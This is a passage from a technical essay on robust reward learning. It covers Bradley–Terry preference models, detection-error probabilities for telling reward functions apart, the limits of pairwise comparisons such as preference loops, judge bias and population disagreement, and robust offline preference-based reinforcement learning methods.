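If the true reward depends on the same features as the proxy, the linear policy is guaranteed to improve on the reference policy in both problems, while the general policy never is. But the true reward in traffic depends on journey time instead of speed, and in the pandemic it also includes political cost. With the correct features, the linear policy loses its guarantee in both problems, and in traffic it does worse than the general policy.

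In the traffic example, the proxy's features repeat its mistake of leaving out how long cars wait on the ramp, so no choice of weights can make the opponent penalize that wait directly. Liu and colleagues did not try the linear version for diabetes treatment, because picking the right health measures would have required medical knowledge.

A set can also shrink without any such assumption. *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Summa and colleagues, 2026) shows that typical sets contain many rewards that rank all policies in the same order. Keeping one reward from each group that shares a ranking leaves the worst-case value unchanged, provided the rewards in a group also give each policy the same total. This makes training easier without making it less cautious. Restricting the features, by contrast, changes the worst case because it excludes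 rewards that would rank the policies differently.

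## A detection test on human comparison data

An expert who audits a delivery robot has to score each trip. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) points out that people often find it far easier to say which of two things they prefer. Developers already collect such comparisons for reward models, and we can use them to try the economists' detection test on objectives.

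### From a reward function to a probability model

A reward function alone predicts no data. It might score answer A at 2 and answer B at 1, but that doesn't tell us how many people will choose A. For that we need a choice model, which turns scores into probabilities. The usual one, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, puts the chance that someone prefers A to B at

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}},$$

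where $r$ is the reward function (not the correlation of the previous section). A gap of 0 between the two scores gives 50%, a gap of 0.405 gives 60%, and a gap of 1 gives 73%.

With this formula, every reward function assigns a probability to every possible set of human choices. Each reward function is therefore a model in the economists' sense, so we can calculate a detection-error probability $p$ for any two of them.

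Suppose one objective scores A and B equally, and another scores A 0.405 higher than B. The first predicts that 50% of judges will prefer A and the second predicts 60%, so telling them apart is the same problem as telling a fair coin from one that lands heads 60% of the time. The last column of the table shows a case where the two objectives are much closer.

| Independent comparisons | $p$ for 50% against 60% | $p$ for 50% against 51% |
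|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.16 | 0.46 |
| 400 | 0.02 | 0.42 |
| 10,000 | Practically 0 | 0.16 |
| 40,000 | Practically 0 | 0.02 |

Developers usually spread their comparisons over many pairs of answers. If the two reward functions make fairly similar predictions, then

$$p \approx \Phi\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i v_i d_i^2}\right),$$

where $d_i$ is how much they disagree about the gap in comparison $i$, and $v_i$ is $q_i(1-q_i)$ for a predicted chance $q_i$. This is the formula from the equity-premium study with $\sqrt{v_i}\,d_i$ in place of the shift $w$. With 100,000 comparisons of closely matched answers, $p$ falls to 0.10 when the two sets of predictions typically differ by only 0.4 percentage points. A large dataset therefore excludes almost every rival that differs from the baseline on a good share of the compared answers.

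The test is much weaker against a rival objective that differs only on a rare kind of answer. If 20 of the 100,000 comparisons concern drug doses, and the two objectives predict 50% and 60% on those 20 and agree on the rest, $p$ is 0.33.

Searches of the preprint server arXiv turned up no paper that applies detection-error probabilities to reward functions, so there seem to be no published values of $p$ for real reward models.

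### Differences that comparisons cannot reveal

Adding a constant to the score of every answer to one prompt changes no prediction, as with the reward models in an ensemble, so $p$ is 0.5 however large the constant is. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore calls the zero level arbitrary for each prompt. A language model chooses between answers to the same prompt, so the constant is harmless unless developers compare scores from different reward functions.

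Adding the same constant to the scores of only some answers can do a lot of harm. Suppose people have compared short answers with short ones and long answers with long ones, but never a short answer with a long one. Adding 10 to the score of every long answer changes no prediction about these comparisons, so $p$ is still 0.5. But a language model trained on the altered reward would write almost only long answers. Pukdee and colleagues find that how efficiently a reward model learns depends on two things, one of which is how well the comparisons connect the answers to each other. They also prove that, when the Bradley–Terry formula is right, ideal training recovers people's true preference probabilities, but only for the kinds of pairs that people compare.

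In the extreme case, the answers are unlike any that people have compared. Two reward functions that agree on all the data can disagree by any amount about such answers, just as the climate planner's damage functions agreed up to 2°C but differed above it. Unlike the planner, the developer can write these answers today and ask people to compare them. About 160 comparisons would bring $p$ down to 0.10 for a rival that predicts 60% instead of 50%. But it is hard to know which answers to ask about before they turn up in training.

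A good fit to the comparisons is also a poor guide to how accurate a reward function is on other behaviour. In a simulated feeding task, *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) compared a reward function trained on partly mislabelled comparisons with one trained on correct labels. The first was closer to the true reward on behaviour like its training data, but further from it on the behaviour a robot produced when trained to maximise reward.

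Comparisons also do little to distinguish objectives when nearly everyone makes the same choice. If one objective puts A ahead by 5 points and another by 6, the predicted shares of people choosing A are 99.3% and 99.8%. After 100 comparisons, $p$ is still about 0.37, whereas with leads of 0 and 1 it would be below 0.01. Even if everyone rejects a terrible answer, we still learn very little about how terrible it is.

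### What the choice model assumes

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists four assumptions behind the Bradley–Terry model that real data often violate: preferences are transitive, a single score determines them, only the difference in scores matters, and comparisons are independent. Since a reward function makes no predictions without a choice model, a mistake in the choice model can make a good reward function look bad.

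Consider the scale of rewards. In an ordinary decision problem, doubling every reward leaves the best policy unchanged, as Grand-Clément (2026) notes in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*. But under Bradley–Terry, doubling raises a prediction of 60% to 69%, and $p$ for the original and doubled rewards is about 0.03 after 400 comparisons. The test would exclude a rival that ranks every answer the same way. (In language-model training, doubling the reward has the same effect as halving the KL coefficient β, so a developer could undo it.)

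Comparisons determine the scale of the rewards only because the model also fixes how noisy people's judgements are. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives Bradley–Terry from a more general model by setting the spread of that noise to 1. If noise varies between topics, the fitted rewards can be badly out of proportion. Suppose 90% of judges prefer an answer without a spelling mistake to one with it, but only 60% prefer an answer without a subtle medical error. The fitted reward gaps are 2.2 and 0.41, so the spelling mistake lowers the reward more than five times as much as the medical error. Yet the judges may care far more about the medical error and find it harder to spot.

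People may also judge behaviour by something other than its total reward. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) considers people who compare short clips of behaviour and could prefer either the clip that collects more reward or the one that comes closer to the best possible behaviour. If one robot starts beside its goal but moves inefficiently, and another starts far away but moves perfectly, the first may collect more reward even though the second comes closer to the best it could do. Someone who assumes the wrong standard will infer the wrong rewards from people's choices.

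Sometimes no reward function fits. Suppose a third of people rank three answers A, B, C, a third rank them B, C, A, and a third rank them C, A, B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) shows that no single reward can explain all three majorities, because the score differences A minus B, B minus C, and C minus A must add up to zero and so can't all be positive.

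If developers compare the three pairs equally often, the best-fitting reward function scores all three answers the same. Suppose instead that 45% of comparisons are between A and B, 45% between B and C, and 10% between C and A. The best fit then ranks A first and predicts that 68% of people prefer A to C, although two thirds actually prefer C. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves more generally that when Bradley–Terry cannot match people's preferences exactly, the fitted reward depends on which answers the developers sampled.

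More data would not correct this ranking. Pukdee and colleagues show that training finds the Bradley–Terry model closest to the data in relative entropy, with each pair weighted by how often people compare it. As the data grew, the detection test would exclude the alternatives with increasing confidence. Developers could notice the loop if they also considered models without a reward function and collected enough comparisons of each pair.

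It is less clear how common such loops are. Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) examined an automated judge that scores summaries in pairs in *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty*. The judge's predictions differed from those of the closest Bradley–Terry model by an average of 3.1 percentage points, and 1.4% of triples formed a loop. The formula is a reasonable approximation for that judge, but human judges might be less consistent.

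### Judges who share a mistake

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a judge may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. Suppose answers A and B are equally good, but A sounds more confident and 60% of judges choose it. The correct objective predicts that only 50% will. A developer who keeps every objective with a $p$ of at least 0.10 would keep the correct one after 100 comparisons but exclude it after 400.

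So more comparisons can make the set worse by removing the true objective and keeping the one that matches the judges' mistake. Only outside evidence about the answers can reveal the mistake, as with an error shared by a whole ensemble.

Judges can also have habits of their own, which makes their comparisons less informative than the same number of independent ones. Suppose 20 judges each make 20 comparisons, and two choices by the same judge have a correlation of 0.1. The 400 comparisons then carry about as much information as 138 independent ones, and $p$ for the 50% and 60% objectives is about 0.12 instead of 0.02. The correct set is therefore larger than one calculated as if all 400 were independent, and a developer who records who made each comparison can allow for this.

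### When people disagree

The test assumes that one of the two models generated the data, but there may be no single true objective if people want different things.

Suppose 60% of people choose the more detailed answer 95% of the time, and the other 40% choose it 5% of the time. Overall, people choose the detailed answer 59% of the time. The first group's objective predicts 95% and the second group's predicts 5%, so 100 comparisons from randomly chosen people are enough to exclude both, leaving a mild preference for detail that nobody in either group has.

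Economists would call this a way of adding up preferences. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that Bradley–Terry training can act as a hidden social welfare function, a rule for weighing one person's wishes against another's. Developers who use this training adopt such a rule, even if unintentionally.

Comparisons of two answers may not even show that people disagree. In one population, half the people rank three answers A, B, C and half rank them C, B, A. In another, all six possible rankings are equally common. In both, every comparison splits 50–50, so $p$ is 0.5 after any number of comparisons from different people. Yet everyone in the first population ranks B second, which could make it a good compromise. If people ranked all three answers instead, five rankings would reduce $p$ to about 0.002. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a more general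 result, that pairwise comparisons cannot identify the mix of preferences in a population and that rankings of three or more answers are necessary.

Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DARC*, handle disagreement and lack of data separately. Their method chooses among $K$ candidate answers, each with ratings from $n$ people. One version lowers an answer's average rating by an amount that reflects how uncertain the average is. This is nearly the same as taking the worst case over a set whose radius, leaving out constants, is

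$$\frac{\ln(K/a)}{n},$$

where $a$ is the accepted chance of error. Four times as many raters make the radius a quarter as large.

Their main rule is the multiplier formula, for which they cite Hansen and Sargent, with people in place of ensemble members. An answer that divides people eight to two therefore has the same value whether ten people rate it or a thousand. This is sensible, because asking more people doesn't make the unhappy ones any happier. But the amount of caution is then a decision about how to treat a minority, so a detection test can't determine it. In their experiments, the method reduced disagreement about the chosen answers while keeping average quality competitive. They calibrated the strength of the uncertainty penalty on a small held-out sample.

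### Sets of reward functions that fit almost as well

The existing method most similar to the detection test comes from offline preference-based reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from a fixed collection of comparisons. Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023) propose three steps in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*.

1. Find the reward function that makes the observed comparisons most probable.
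2. Keep every reward function whose log likelihood is within a margin ζ of that maximum.
3. Choose the policy with the best worst case over the set, after subtracting each reward function's average on a reference policy.

Comparisons measure only differences in reward, which leaves arbitrary constants that the subtraction in step 3 removes. As long as the set contains the true reward, the chosen policy is at least as good as the reference policy.

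For the margin, they prove that their guarantee holds with

$$\zeta = c \ln\frac{\mathcal{N}}{a},$$

where $\mathcal{N}$ measures how many distinguishable reward functions the developer is considering and $a$ is again the chance of error. If rewards are weighted sums of known features, $\ln \mathcal{N}$ grows roughly in proportion to the number of features. The constant $c$ has no stated value, so the formula shows how the margin should grow but doesn't give a number to use.

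We can translate ζ into a detection-error probability. In large samples, a reward function at the edge of the set has

$$p \approx \Phi\left(-\sqrt{\zeta/2}\right)$$

against the best-fitting one. A $p$ of 0.10 corresponds to a margin of about 3.3, the same radius as in the equity-premium study. The two methods therefore give sets of the same shape, and differ only in how large they make them.

The difference in size can be very large. The table uses the standard large-sample approximation for a reward function with a fixed number of weights to estimate, and assumes the choice model is right.

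| Weights to estimate | ζ needed to include the true reward 95% of the time | $p$ at the edge of that set | Chance that the set with $p \ge 0.10$ includes the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9 | 0.16 | 99% |
| 5 | 5.5 | 0.05 | 75% |
| 10 | 9.2 | 0.02 | 23% |
| 100 | 62 | About 1 in 80 million | Practically 0 |

If the reward function has one weight, the economists' usual threshold gives a set slightly wider than a 95% confidence set, but with 100 weights the set almost certainly leaves out the true reward function. Each weight has a small estimation error, and together these errors make the best-fitting reward function easy to tell from the true one, even if no single prediction is far off. This problem did not arise in the equity-premium study because the household feared an error in only one number, the average growth rate.

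A developer could choose the larger margin, but the imagined opponent could then move any one weight about 4.3 times as far as with $p = 0.10$. The approximation doesn't apply directly to reward models for language, which have millions or billions of weights, but a threshold of 10% or 20% borrowed from macroeconomics would have no justification for those models.

Zhan and colleagues also bound how far the chosen policy can fall short of any target policy. The bound shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons, but it is multiplied by a measure of how poorly the data cover the target policy. The bound can be infinite if the comparisons provide no information about some of what the target policy does.

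Later work uses this kind of set in theory but largely avoids it in practice. *In-Dataset Trajectory Return Regularization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses the same margin in its analysis, and *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) builds similar sets for both people's preferences and how the environment behaves. In *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Kang and Oh (2025) object that finding the worst case over such a set is intractable for neural networks. They let the opponent choose any reward function but penalize it for departing from the fitted one, which replaces an entropy-style limit with a penalty, much as multiplier preferences do.

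Kang and Oh tested their cautious method on eight simulated robot tasks, such as turning a dial or opening a drawer, with a computer generating the comparisons from the true reward. With 500 comparisons, the robots succeeded 54% of the time on average, against 49% for a standard method that treats the same kind of fitted reward as correct. With 1,000 comparisons, the figures were 56% and 51%. Results varied widely by task. With 500 comparisons, the cautious method raised success from under 1% to 64% on one button-pressing task but lowered it from 87% to 27% on a sweeping task. Kang and Oh used the same penalty weight for all the tasks, and report that many weights work but that tuning improves the results. In their theory, the weight depends on how well the data cover the best policy, which a developer would not normally know.

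### Sets around the preference probabilities

Ahmed and colleagues avoid the Bradley–Terry assumption by not using a reward function. They start from an estimate of how often people prefer each answer to each other answer. Their set contains every table of such probabilities whose relative entropy to the estimate, summed over all pairs of answers to a prompt, is at most ρ. They then look for the policy whose answers win most often in the worst case, when an opponent picks both the probabilities from this set and the competing answers. The method can handle loops such as the one with A, B and C.

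With ρ = 0.02, the opponent can move one pair from 50% to 60% and leave the rest unchanged. With eight answers, and so 28 pairs, it can instead move every evenly matched pair by about 1.9 percentage points.

Ahmed and colleagues say that experts or users will generally choose ρ, or that statistical bounds can be used to choose it so that the set contains every plausible table. They tried a range of values in their experiments.

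- In 60 artificial problems, three answers formed a loop with one very close pair. A policy trained with ρ = 0.2 had a better worst case at that radius than a policy that trusted the estimates, in all 60 problems. A policy trained with ρ = 0.4 did worse on average than the trusting one when the real departure was at most 0.1.
- For 8,000 film-review prompts, they simulated three groups of readers with different tastes and then perturbed the pooled preferences. In the main comparison, the robust policy beat the trusting one under at least 77% of the perturbed preferences at every radius tried. The smallest radius, 0.01, did best.
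- In a summarisation task, three language models that had played no part in training judged the summaries. The robust policy won between 49% and 73% of comparisons with the trusting one, and was ahead in five of six cases. No radius was best for every judge.

These results are encouraging for a small amount of robustness, but they don't show how to choose ρ. The detection test could provide a rule. If people compare every pair $n$ times, a $p$ of 0.10 corresponds to a ρ of about 3.3/$n$, or 0.033 for 100 comparisons of each pair. But eight answers give 28 probabilities to estimate, and a set that includes all the true ones 95% of the time needs a ρ of about 21/$n$. To justify a ρ of 0.01 at that 95% level, developers would need roughly 2,100 comparisons of each pair, or about 58,000 for a single prompt. They will usually have to estimate the probabilities with a model fitted across many prompts,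 and ρ would then also have to allow for that model's errors on answers nobody has compared.
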